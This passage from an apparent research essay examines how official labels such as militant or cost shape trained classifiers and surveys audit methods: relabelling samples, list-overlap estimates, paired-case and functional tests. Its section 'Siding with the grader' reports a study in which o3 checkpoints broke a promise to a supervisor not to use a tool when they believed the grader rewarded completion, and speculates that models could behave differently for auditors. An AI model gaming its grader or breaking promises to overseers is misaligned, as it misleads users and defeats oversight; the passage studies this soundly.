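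In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found something similar for a model's own behaviour. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic decisions without describing the decisions as risky, and the models described themselves as inclined to take risks. Models trained to write insecure code could also report that their code was insecure.

A model fine-tuned on strike files might be able to state that unidentified men count as militants, even if none of the files contains that rule. This would suggest that it represents the rule as the CIA's practice, separately from other definitions. But the model could also be repeating press coverage of that practice from its pretraining. A researcher could exclude this explanation by training the model on labels that follow an invented, unpublished rule. A model can follow a pattern without being able to describe it, so audits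 should not treat failure to state a rule as strong evidence that the model has not learned it.

### Siding with the grader

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader (often another program) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader scores answers against an agency's labels, a model can succeed by predicting which answers the grader will score highly, even if its users want to know something else.

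*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) introduces a way to measure reward-seeking. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that seeks a high score from its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

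They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one coding test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
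| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before the extra fine-tuning, so the 87% was close to its normal rate. Its behaviour changed more when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence relative to that of users, leadership and a fictional European law grew during training. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. This makes it unlikely that the grader's influence grew only because later versions were better at absorbing the documents.

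These tests make it more plausible that a model would switch definitions with context, though none of them involved a contested category. A model trained this way might apply the agency's definition when the context suggests the agency will grade the answer, and a court's definition when it suggests a lawyer will. An outside auditor could then see different behaviour from what the agency's own staff see. This inference rests on one training run and mostly short coding tasks. It is also less relevant to ordinary fine-tuning on labels, where no separate grader scores the model's answers. Researchers could test it more directly with documents in which the grader follows an agency's counting rule and users want a court's definition, then swap the two definitions.

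### Official labels in pretraining text

An official label can reach a language model without anyone assembling a labelled dataset. When an army announces that it has killed 12 militants, news sites repeat the phrase, and the model learns to predict it during pretraining. The articles rarely explain how the army decided who was a militant. Coverage also differs between languages, so the language of a question can affect which account a model gives.

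Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They gave the date and place of each strike and repeated each question 50 times in each side's language. On average, the model's estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with margins of error of 11 and 12 percentage points.

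GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when the question was in the attacker's language. It gave 50 such answers in Hebrew and 52 in Turkish, compared with seven in Arabic and none in Kurdish. Some Turkish answers described Kurdish militants killing 13 Turks in a cave. Counting these evasive answers as zero deaths would increase the average gap to more than 50%.

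The answers also described the dead differently. When the researchers asked more generally what had happened in the Israeli strikes, the Arabic answers mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as the Hebrew ones, and mentioned children being killed six times as often. The Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones. These differences in description are closer to a difference in labels than the differences in death tolls are, although the answers may also have described different events.

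For strikes that the Arabic press covered, its reports roughly matched an independent conflict database, while GPT-3.5's figures were higher than the press reports in both Arabic and Hebrew. The model therefore does not seem to have learned the Israeli count in Hebrew and the Palestinian count in Arabic. Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest that it confused these strikes with deadlier, more famous ones or with running totals. Missing coverage probably explains many of the evasive answers, since the researchers found a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes.

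### Newer models and different wording

Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated a small part of their study on GPT-4, using ten strikes from each conflict, and found the same pattern. The available work on 2025 and 2026 models covers related questions but does not replicate the fatality estimates. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) presents 20 statements about the war in Ukraine to GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages. It proposes that rival accounts spread through text in different languages, enter training data and reappear in models' answers. Its 67,200 scores measure agreement with the statements, so they can't show whether newer models still give different death tolls.

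Other evidence suggests that language sometimes matters very little. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found a relatively low probability that models would change their position on a country when the researchers switched from English to French, Russian or Chinese. Both results could be right, because a model may have a stable opinion of a well-known country but depend on patchy local coverage for an obscure airstrike.

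Rewording a request within one language can have a large effect. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) examined requests for "balanced" accounts of documented atrocities, using phrases such as "give me both sides". The five most affected model configurations failed 87% to 100% of the time, while most configurations failed 13% to 20% of the time without such pressure. One request was to remove the word "genocide" from the opening of a summary about Srebrenica and treat the matter as an open question. These models could evidently produce the documented account but abandoned it under pressure, which fits switching between accounts better than losing the concept.

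### Models as annotators

When a model labels training data for another model, it can pass on its definition. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested whether rewording reports of violence in West Africa changed the labels that models gave them. Wording that made an actor seem less legitimate changed 37.5% of the labels from a model called Olmo, 32.5% from Mistral, 17.5% from Llama and 10% from Gemma. The samples were small, and Olmo's true rate could plausibly be between 23% and 54%. Even so, a model like this could label the same killing differently depending on whether a ministry or a witness described it.

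A specialised model, AfroConfliBERT, changed none of its labels in the same test. That consistency is useful only if its labels are right.

Passing labels through a model can also remove the exceptions in a counting rule. In the earlier example, the agency labelled 99.5% of the armed men and 95.5% of the unarmed men as militants. If a model trained on those labels then labelled new cases with a 50% cut-off, it would mark every man as a militant. The next model would be trained on data in which armed and unarmed men have identical labels and no man has been cleared by evidence. Keeping the first model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers would preserve the four-point difference but not correct it.

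The weak-to-strong experiments directly tested training one model on labels written by another. Burns and colleagues found that student models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the mistakes. Developers who train a model this way may not know where its copied mistakes came from, because a file of model-written labels needn't include any record of the analysts or their default for unknown cases.

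Using several models as annotators helps only if they make different mistakes. Li and Cai show that disagreements between annotators reveal how their errors differ but not the error they have in common. That shared error could be a default that all the models learned from the same official statements. Li and Cai propose adding some correct labels, which for a disputed category means labels that follow the user's chosen definition. The number of correct labels needed to decide how much weight to give each annotator depends on how many annotators there are and how they differ, rather than on the size of the student model.

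## Testing labels against outside evidence

A developer needs outside evidence to check whether a label matches the target concept. Outside evidence is information about the cases that comes from a source other than the counting rule. It is often expensive to collect, but a test may need only a small amount.

### Why held-out tests are circular

A held-out test can detect a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned the counting rule, because analysts applied the same rule to the held-out cases. In the invented strike file, the model that flags every man agrees with 98% of the labels, and it would match about the same share on new cases from the same agency.

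A different way of scoring the model would not solve this, because two files can have identical labels but very different shares of real fighters. Any test that uses only the labels must give both files the same result, even if it is repeated on several random splits of the data.

The problem also affects comparisons between models and people. *Ground(less) Truth* points out that researchers usually judge human experts, algorithms and combinations of the two by how often they match the labels already in a dataset. If the dataset labels a dead shopkeeper a militant, an analyst who correctly identifies him as a civilian is marked wrong.

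Testing a model at a new site can reveal other failures. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening condition. In outside tests, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The testers could detect this failure because they could establish which patients had sepsis. Testing a militant classifier at a new site would reveal much less if the army there also counted unidentified men as militants.

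### Relabelling a random sample

A direct way to check labels is to have reviewers relabel some cases under a rival definition. That definition, including how to handle unclear evidence, is written down before anyone sees the sample. The organisers then draw cases at random and hide the original labels so that they can't influence the reviewers. Deleting the label column may not be enough, since a strike report can reveal the label by calling a house a "militant compound". The sample should also include people the agency labelled civilians, so that reviewers can't assume everyone in it was labelled a militant.

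In the invented file of 1,000 deaths, the agency labelled 780 men as militants. Suppose reviewers examine 100 of these men and find that 49 do not meet the rival definition. The estimate is that 49% of the militant labels are wrong under that definition, with a standard error of

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The usual 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 10 percentage points either way. The true share is therefore probably between 39% and 59%, or roughly 300 to 460 men. The actual number in the example is 380. Halving the margin normally takes four times as many cases, or about 400, but about 260 would be enough here because they would make up a third of all the men with the label.

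Reviewers can't use this sample to find fighters whom the agency labelled civilians, so they need a separate sample from the 220 people with that label. If they checked 100 of them and found no fighters, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of the civilian labels were wrong.

Relabelling can also reveal label bias if reviewers sample each group separately. In the earlier version of the file with a town and a remote valley, 140 of the 380 militant labels near the town were wrong under the rival definition, as were 240 of the 400 in the valley. Samples of 100 militant labels from each place would typically contain about 37 wrong labels near the town and 60 in the valley. The margin of error on that 23-point difference is about 13 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it.

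Reviewers make mistakes too. Chew and colleagues describe these sources of error: hard cases, a reviewer's consistent tendencies and passing distraction. Having several people label the same cases, and having each person label some cases twice, helps to separate them. Repeated labeling won't expose a habit that all the reviewers share, so a panel of the agency's former analysts would be a poor choice.

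Some cases will remain unsettled. Suppose the reviewers decide that 29 of the 100 men were not fighters and 31 were, but can't decide about the other 40. The share of wrong labels could then be anywhere from 29% to 69%, before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out the unsettled cases gives 29 out of 60, or 48%, but this assumes that the 40 men resemble the other 60. That assumption is doubtful if the cases the reviewers could settle were mainly those where relatives or reporters had collected evidence.

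A rival definition that presumes people to be civilians when in doubt would make all 40 labels wrong, bringing the total share of wrong labels to 69%. That figure is a reasonable answer to whether the agency had enough evidence for its labels, but it doesn't estimate how many of the men were fighters, so the unsettled cases are best reported separately. A larger sample would not narrow the range much, because the uncertainty comes from missing evidence about each man. If a file records only sex, age and place of death, reviewers will have to look for witnesses or court papers to settle the case.

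### Comparing scores with a measured outcome

Sometimes an institution has a second measurement that is closer to the target concept than the label is. Researchers can then check whether people from different groups who have the same score also have the same average result on that measurement. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) for the commercial algorithm mentioned earlier, which predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their need for care.

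The algorithm helped a large academic hospital choose patients for a programme that gave extra support to people with complex illnesses. It used one year's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

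Black and white patients with similar scores had almost the same later medical costs, which is the label the algorithm was trained to predict. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

The results for health were very different. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were.

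The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

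| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did reasonably well at finding expensive patients and ill patients, so a developer could have defended any of the three labels. But the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

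Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

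This is strong evidence, partly because errors in the health data probably made the gap in health look smaller than it was. A doctor has to see patients to diagnose them, so people with less access to care probably have more undiagnosed illnesses.

The method needs scores and outcomes for the same people, and it can mislead if the scores affect the outcomes. For instance, if the programme had quickly made its patients healthier, their later health would not show how ill they were when the algorithm scored them. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind. The problem is much harder for a targeting system, because a strike can kill the person whose status the researchers want to establish and destroy evidence about them.

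### Checking what else a score predicts

A developer who lacks a good measure of the target concept may still know what a model should not predict. A classifier for militants should not simply identify men, and an admissions model should not simply identify white applicants. Amanda Coston turns this idea into a statistical test in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*.

The developer chooses one or more acceptable outcomes and one forbidden outcome, then uses part of the data to convert the model's scores into probabilities for each. The developer uses the remaining cases to test whether the model predicts the acceptable outcome with less error than the forbidden one. If there are several acceptable outcomes, the developer ranks all the outcomes for each person by how well the model predicted them and checks whether the forbidden one tends to rank low. Passing the test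 is evidence that the model is not mainly predicting the forbidden outcome, but failing is inconclusive because the sample may be too small to show a real difference.

In the strike file, the forbidden outcome could be whether the person was a man. The model that flags every man predicts this perfectly, but it gets the agency's label wrong for the 20 men whom evidence cleared. It would therefore fail the test even if the agency's label were the only acceptable outcome. That failure could alert a developer to the rule, but only if the developer had already thought to test for sex.

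Coston tried the test on a model that used law students' admissions test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether they would get above-median first-year grades. The acceptable outcomes to predict were first-year grades, later cumulative grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was the outcome it predicted worst for 45.7% of students, but failed for race, which was the outcome it predicted best for 91%. A second model, trained to make race harder to infer, also failed.

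The 91% figure is less striking given that 93% of the students in the data were white. A model with no information about individuals could give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its log loss for each white student would be 0.07 on race and 0.69 on grades, so it would predict race better than grades for 93% of students. Converting the scores separately for each outcome does not remove this difference.

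The first model's AUROC is a better reason for concern because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for the first-year grades the model was trained to predict.

Coston also tested COMPAS scores, with rearrest within two years as the acceptable outcome and being under 25 and being Black as the forbidden outcomes. COMPAS did not pass for either forbidden outcome, though it came very close for race (p = 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025). AUROC was almost the same for all three outcomes, at 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. Fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25, so the result for age may partly have the same cause as the 91% figure for law students.

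The test can detect some wrong targets, but passing it would not have shown that COMPAS predicts reoffending. As Coston acknowledges, a model can predict rearrest better than it predicts age or race even if rearrest is a poor proxy for crime.

### Setting bounds when nobody knows the truth

Researchers may never find a satisfactory measure of reoffending, but they can still calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a method for doing this with court risk scores.

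They start with "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended but were never arrested for it. Suppose that a tool flags *F* people who are not rearrested, out of *N* people who are not rearrested in total, and that *h* of the *N* are hidden recidivists. If the tool flagged all of the hidden recidivists, they were correct predictions that the records count as false alarms. If it flagged none of them, all *F* false alarms were real. The true false-alarm rate must therefore satisfy

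(*F* − *h*) / (*N* − *h*) ≤ true rate ≤ *F* / (*N* − *h*),

provided that *h* is no larger than *F*.

Group B in the earlier example had 120 false alarms among 700 people who were not rearrested, a recorded rate of 17%. If 60 of those 700 people reoffended without being caught, the true rate could be anywhere from 60 out of 640 (9%) to 120 out of 640 (19%). The records can't narrow this range, because they don't show who those 60 people were.

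Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to ProPublica's COMPAS data. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that there were no wrongful arrests and that arrest records were accurate for Black defendants. Hidden recidivism among white defendants therefore represents how much more reoffending police missed in that group than among Black defendants. If this difference amounted to 12% of white defendants, both groups would have reoffended at the same rate.

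The gaps between COMPAS's error rates for Black and white defendants mostly became larger when the two groups were assumed to reoffend equally often. This held for most ways of dividing the defendants who reoffended without being rearrested between those COMPAS had flagged and those it hadn't. The gaps should have shrunk if, as some people had argued, they existed only because the two groups had different rearrest rates.

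The finding that a COMPAS score meant about the same risk for both races was also fragile. The recorded data easily passed a standard test of this, with a p-value of 0.49. But the tool would fail the test if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without it being recorded. If the researchers limited how many unrecorded reoffenders could have the same score, it would take 30.

A small amount of hidden reoffending could also overturn the opposite conclusion. The researchers built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. If 1,001 white offenders (6.9% of all white reoffenders) had reoffended without being caught, the score could have been equally accurate for both groups as a measure of reoffending.

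These examples show what is possible given the records, which may be far from what is likely, because they place the hidden recidivists wherever they would change the result most. The bounds can also be too wide to be useful. COMPAS had an AUROC of 0.69 for white defendants, but with 12% hidden recidivism the true value could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84.

Researchers can narrow the bounds if they have evidence about who escapes arrest, such as surveys of self-reported offences. They also need to know which group's offences the police miss more often. The FBI data on violent crime described earlier suggests that in some places police miss more offences by Black offenders, so the simplifying assumption would have the direction of the difference wrong for those crimes. The paper's supplement shows how to drop this assumption.

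The same approach gives a break-even point for the strike file. The agency's labels imply that 780 of the 1,000 dead were militants. The claim that most of the dead were militants holds if fewer than 280 of the 780 militant labels, or 36%, are wrong. The estimate from the relabelled sample is that 39% to 59% are wrong, so the claim would fail under the rival definition, provided the reviewers could settle nearly every case.

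### Estimating deaths missing from every list

The methods described so far can only check cases that are in the file. Casualty statisticians often need to know how many deaths nobody recorded. Adding up the available lists doesn't give that number, because such lists are nearly always incomplete and unrepresentative, as *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019) explains. Statisticians can instead use the overlap between lists to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them.

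HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, gives a small example. List A has 10 victims, list B has 8, and 2 people are on both, so the lists contain 16 different people. Two of the 8 people on list B, or 25%, are also on list A. If list A includes the same share of all victims, the total is 10 / 0.25 = 40, and 24 deaths are missing from both lists. In general,

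estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) / number on both.

The formula assumes that the group of victims does not change during the count, that researchers match names perfectly, and that every victim is equally likely to appear on a given list. It also assumes independence, meaning that being on one list does not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. Matching errors can have a large effect. If a spelling difference caused researchers to miss one of the two matches in the example, the estimate would double to 80.

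The lists are rarely independent. Two organisations may read the same newspapers, or the same frightened families may avoid both, so the lists overlap more than independent lists would and the estimate is too low. If the organisations work in different regions or with rival communities, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, examined a US government estimate of killings by police in 2003–2009 and 2011. Two official databases had 1,681 deaths in common, while 1,939 appeared only in the first and 1,704 only in the second. Applied to these figures, the formula gives

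3,620 × 3,385 / 1,681 ≈ 7,290 deaths,

of which 5,324 were on at least one list. The government made separate estimates for different kinds of cases and added them up, which gave 7,427.

That figure was probably too low. For one of the databases, 26 states had relied entirely on the media to find deaths, and a killing that attracts reporters may also be more likely to enter the other database. To estimate this effect, Lum and Ball measured how strongly lists of killings depended on one another in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria. Most pairs of lists overlapped more than independent lists would. If the American databases were similar, police had killed about 10,000 people, and nearly half were on neither list. This estimate relies on comparing the United States with countries that had recent wars, though the degree of dependence was fairly similar across all five countries.

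A third list lets researchers compare estimates from different pairs. *How many were killed in Guatemala, 1978–1996?* (Hjort, 2023) gives the overlaps between three lists of people killed there (REMHI, CEH and CIIDH), which together contain 47,803 deaths. Applying the two-list formula to each pair gives very different totals.

| Pair of lists | Deaths on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| REMHI and CEH | 4,336 | 120,000 |
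| REMHI and CIIDH | 1,027 | 168,000 |
| CEH and CIIDH | 1,291 | 159,000 |

The differences are too large to be due to chance, so the formula's assumptions must fail for at least one pair. With three or more lists, statisticians can use models that allow for dependence between pairs. They still have to assume something about the people on none of the lists, since no data describes them.

Definitions can also distort these estimates. Suppose an army lists 400 militants it has killed, a human rights group lists 300 civilians killed in the same campaign, and 20 names are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 6,000 deaths, even though the lists contain only 680 different people. The overlap is small because the two organisations were trying to list different people, so researchers can learn very little from it about how many deaths are missing from both lists.

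The 20 shared names are more useful for checking labels because investigators can look into each person whom one organisation calls a militant and the other calls a civilian. This requires both sides to release names, or at least dates and places, which American officials did not do for the drone strikes.

### When the outside evidence is biased too

If 49 of 100 militant labels don't meet a rival definition, the test has measured how often the two definitions disagree, but it hasn't shown which one is better. An institution could therefore fairly object that critics who treat the reviewers' answers as the truth are only replacing one contested label with another. The disagreement rate is still useful to someone reading the file, who couldn't otherwise tell how much the labels depend on the definition.

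Once a user has chosen a target concept, it helps to know which way the outside evidence is probably biased. A family might hide a man's membership of an armed group to protect a compensation claim, so their statement that he was a civilian is weaker evidence than their admission that he was a fighter. An army that wants to report success has an incentive to count the dead as fighters, so its record that a dead man was a civilian deserves more weight than its record that he was a fighter.

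Agreement between sources is most informative when they have different reasons for being wrong. Suppose a man is equally likely to have been a fighter or a civilian. A source describes 90% of civilians as civilians, but also 30% of fighters. If it calls this man a civilian, the probability that he was one rises from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

If a second source has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, and it also calls him a civilian, the probability rises to

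0.9² / (0.9² + 0.3²) = 90%.

But if the second source merely copied the first, the probability stays at 75%.

Investigators need to trace where each source got its information. Two casualty databases that rely on the same news agency may count as only one piece of evidence about a death. The NSA's check on SKYNET had a similar weakness, because the agency might have selected some of its existing targets using the same travel patterns as the model. A hospital record and a witness who has never seen it would provide better evidence together, even if each is less reliable than the agency's file.

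## Testing the model for the rule it learned

An evaluator with little outside evidence about real people can still invent case files and see how the model classifies them. The evaluator decides what each file contains, so the test requires no witnesses or court papers.

### Paired cases

A paired-case test changes one attribute of a case and keeps the rest fixed. Suppose two files each summarise three weeks of drone footage of someone who opened a pharmacy every morning, never carried a weapon and never met anyone from the local armed group. One describes a 25-year-old man and the other a 25-year-old woman. A model gives the man a 70% chance of being a militant and the woman a 2% chance.

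If "militant" means someone who takes part in fighting, that gap is very hard to defend. Men may well fight more often than women, but that difference matters little when there is strong evidence about a particular person. Suppose half the men in the area fight and 1% of the women do. The correct probabilities then depend on how common the evidence is among people who fight compared with people who don't.

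| Evidence in the file | Man of 25 | Woman of 25 | Justified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% | 49 points |
| 10 times as common among non-fighters | 9% | 0.1% | 9 points |
| 1,000 times as common among non-fighters | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1 points |

With an empty file, a gap of 49 points would be correct, so it could come from a real difference between men and women as easily as from a counting rule. If the pharmacy footage is as strong as the evidence in the last row, no plausible difference between the sexes explains a gap of 68 points, because this man's chance of being a fighter would be below 1% even if 90% of the men fought.

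The kind of evidence matters as well as its strength. The rule that officials described to the *New York Times* exempted men whom explicit intelligence had cleared. If both files contained a report proving the person's innocence, a model that had learned the rule and its exception would classify both people as civilians and pass the test. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that counts under a rival definition but that the agency's analysts usually ignored. Three weeks without fighting would be weaker evidence of civilian status under a definition based on membership, since a group's treasurer might never carry a weapon.

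A gap shows that sex affects the output, but not that the agency's labels caused the effect. A language model may have learned the same association from news reports during pretraining. Running the same pairs on the original model, before the agency's fine-tuning, would help separate the two causes.

One pair can also mislead, so evaluators use many and count how often the answer flips. Suppose that in 200 pairs, the model flags only the man 30 times and only the woman 6 times. The other 164 pairs get matching answers, so they aren't evidence of an effect in either direction. If sex made no difference, each of the 36 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 14,000 tries. This is an exact form of McNemar's test. The effect size is (30 − 6) / 200, or 12 percentage points.

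In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the whole procedure. A language model read a sample of 30 job, loan or university applications and suggested attributes that might affect decisions. The software then wrote paired versions of the applications and ran McNemar's test on the results, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of attributes tested. Across seven models, it found effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and new effects, including one from the formality of an applicant's writing. In hiring, the gender and race effects favoured women and Black applicants by about three to five percentage points.

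The models often left these influences out of their written reasoning. When one sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan, the model cited religion as a factor only 12.4% of the time. A targeting model's explanation could similarly describe a man's movements without mentioning his sex, even if it influenced the result.

Changing one attribute can make the rest of the file implausible. Arcuschin and colleagues used software to filter out faulty pairs, but it let through an applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. In a strike file, changing "man" to "woman" would make the case implausible if the footage came from an all-male tribal meeting.

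Evaluators can also swap the parties to a conflict. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives a model two legally identical scenarios about the laws of war, with the aggressor and target countries swapped. Another model then rates how inconsistent the two answers are. Invented scenarios suit this test better than famous events, because when *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* swapped the participants in disputed historical events, the models sometimes detected that something was wrong, and their answers no longer showed how they would treat an ordinary case.

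### A test suite for hate speech

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, the best-known collection of such cases for content moderation. It is a functional test suite, meaning each group of cases checks one ability. They interviewed 21 staff at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research, and listed 59 abilities. They kept 29, of which 18 involve hateful posts and 11 involve harmless posts that closely resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

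Five trained annotators checked each case. The researchers removed any case where fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with others built from the same template, leaving 3,728 cases. They then tested two versions of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned on a different collection of Twitter posts, and two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

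| Share classified correctly | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 76% | 66% | 90% | 9% |
| All harmless cases | 36% | 49% | 48% | 87% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Posts that quote hate to condemn it | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |

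SiftNinja did well on most harmless cases only because it labeled nearly everything harmless. The other three models seem to have learned something close to a keyword rule, in which a group's name near a violent or insulting phrase counts as hate. Meta's old policy on "shaheed" deliberately applied a similarly mistaken rule.

The suite gives only indirect evidence about why a model fails, but the two BERT models have the same architecture, so their training data is the most likely explanation for their different weaknesses. On cases that differed only in the group they named, the first model was right for 71% of those about disabled people and 35% of those about women. The second was right for 37% and 52%, respectively.

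*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. *HateModerate* (2023) tests detectors against Facebook's written content policies instead of a general definition. Google's and OpenAI's moderation tools and two popular open-source models all failed some of its cases.

### Cases that separate two definitions

Röttger and colleagues left out contested cases, such as hateful jokes, because the people they interviewed disagreed about them. An evaluator who wants to know which definition a model has learned needs such cases. The evaluator first writes down the agency's rule and a rival definition, then finds the facts for which the two lead to different answers. Under the rival definition here, a person's status depends on whether they take part in fighting, and anyone whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian.

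| Case | Agency's rule, applied strictly | Rival definition |
|---|---|---|
| Man filmed firing at soldiers | Militant | Militant |
| Girl of six asleep in a house | Civilian | Civilian |
| Unidentified man of 25 standing near a target | Militant | Civilian |
| Woman of 25 filmed firing a mortar | Civilian | Militant |

The first two rows are controls. A model that gets them wrong is probably not following either definition, or can't read the files.

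Suppose the evaluator writes 50 cases like the third row and 50 like the fourth. The definitions disagree on all 100, so each answer matches exactly one definition. If the model matches the agency's rule on 46 of the men and 41 of the women, it has followed that rule in 87 of the 100 cases. The test includes women because a model that flagged everyone would match the agency's rule on all 50 men without having learned anything about sex. That model would match on none of the women, so its total would be only 50 out of 100.

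A total near 50 can also mean that the model is guessing, or that it follows a third definition. The institution's written definition is an obvious candidate, since the rules analysts apply in practice can differ from it.

In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) tested hate speech models for that gap. They broke the definitions behind six datasets into parts, such as which groups count as targets and whether insults against dominant groups count. "White men are trash" is hate speech under some of these definitions but not others. They then added cases to the HateCheck test suite and adjusted its labels to fit each definition. Finally, they trained models on each dataset and checked whether they were at least 80% accurate on every part that the dataset's definition covered.

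Most of the models did poorly on content that their dataset's definition explicitly mentioned. Models trained on a dataset about sexism and racism did badly at detecting both. Models trained on the best dataset followed most of its definition, but they flagged attacks on white people, which the definition excluded. Of that dataset's training posts containing the word "white", 746 were labeled "hate" and 394 were not. Many of the posts expressed white superiority, so the models may have learned to associate the word itself with hate.

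### Fitting a readable model to the outputs

Separating cases work only if the evaluator already has a rival rule in mind. The evaluator can also run the classifier on many cases and train a small, readable model, often called a surrogate, to predict its outputs. The surrogate might be a decision tree with a few yes-or-no questions, or a logistic regression that gives each feature a weight. The evaluator then checks how often the surrogate agrees with the classifier on new cases and reads the rule from the surrogate's questions or weights.

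Testing a model for the rule it learned can work well when the rule is simple. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with random preferences about five attributes. Macbeth, for instance, might care more about a flat's ceiling height than its size. The researchers then fitted logistic regressions to 50 new choices per character, and the resulting weights correlated at 0.84 with the intended preferences.

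Correlated features can make a surrogate model misleading. Suppose a classifier flags every man and no women, and the evaluator fits a decision tree, as the surrogate, to its outputs on 500 men and 500 women from an agency's files. If 95% of the men and 5% of the women were armed, the rule "flag anyone armed" would agree with the classifier 95% of the time. An evaluator who left sex out of the tree's features could easily conclude that the classifier looks for weapons. If every man and no woman had been armed, a tree with both features could split on either one and match the classifier perfectly.

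The evaluator can fix this by writing test cases in which the features vary independently. With 250 cases each of armed men, unarmed men, armed women and unarmed women, the weapons rule matches the classifier's output only half the time, while "flag every man" matches it every time. Some of these combinations will be rare in real life, so the evaluator has to check that the classifier handles them sensibly.

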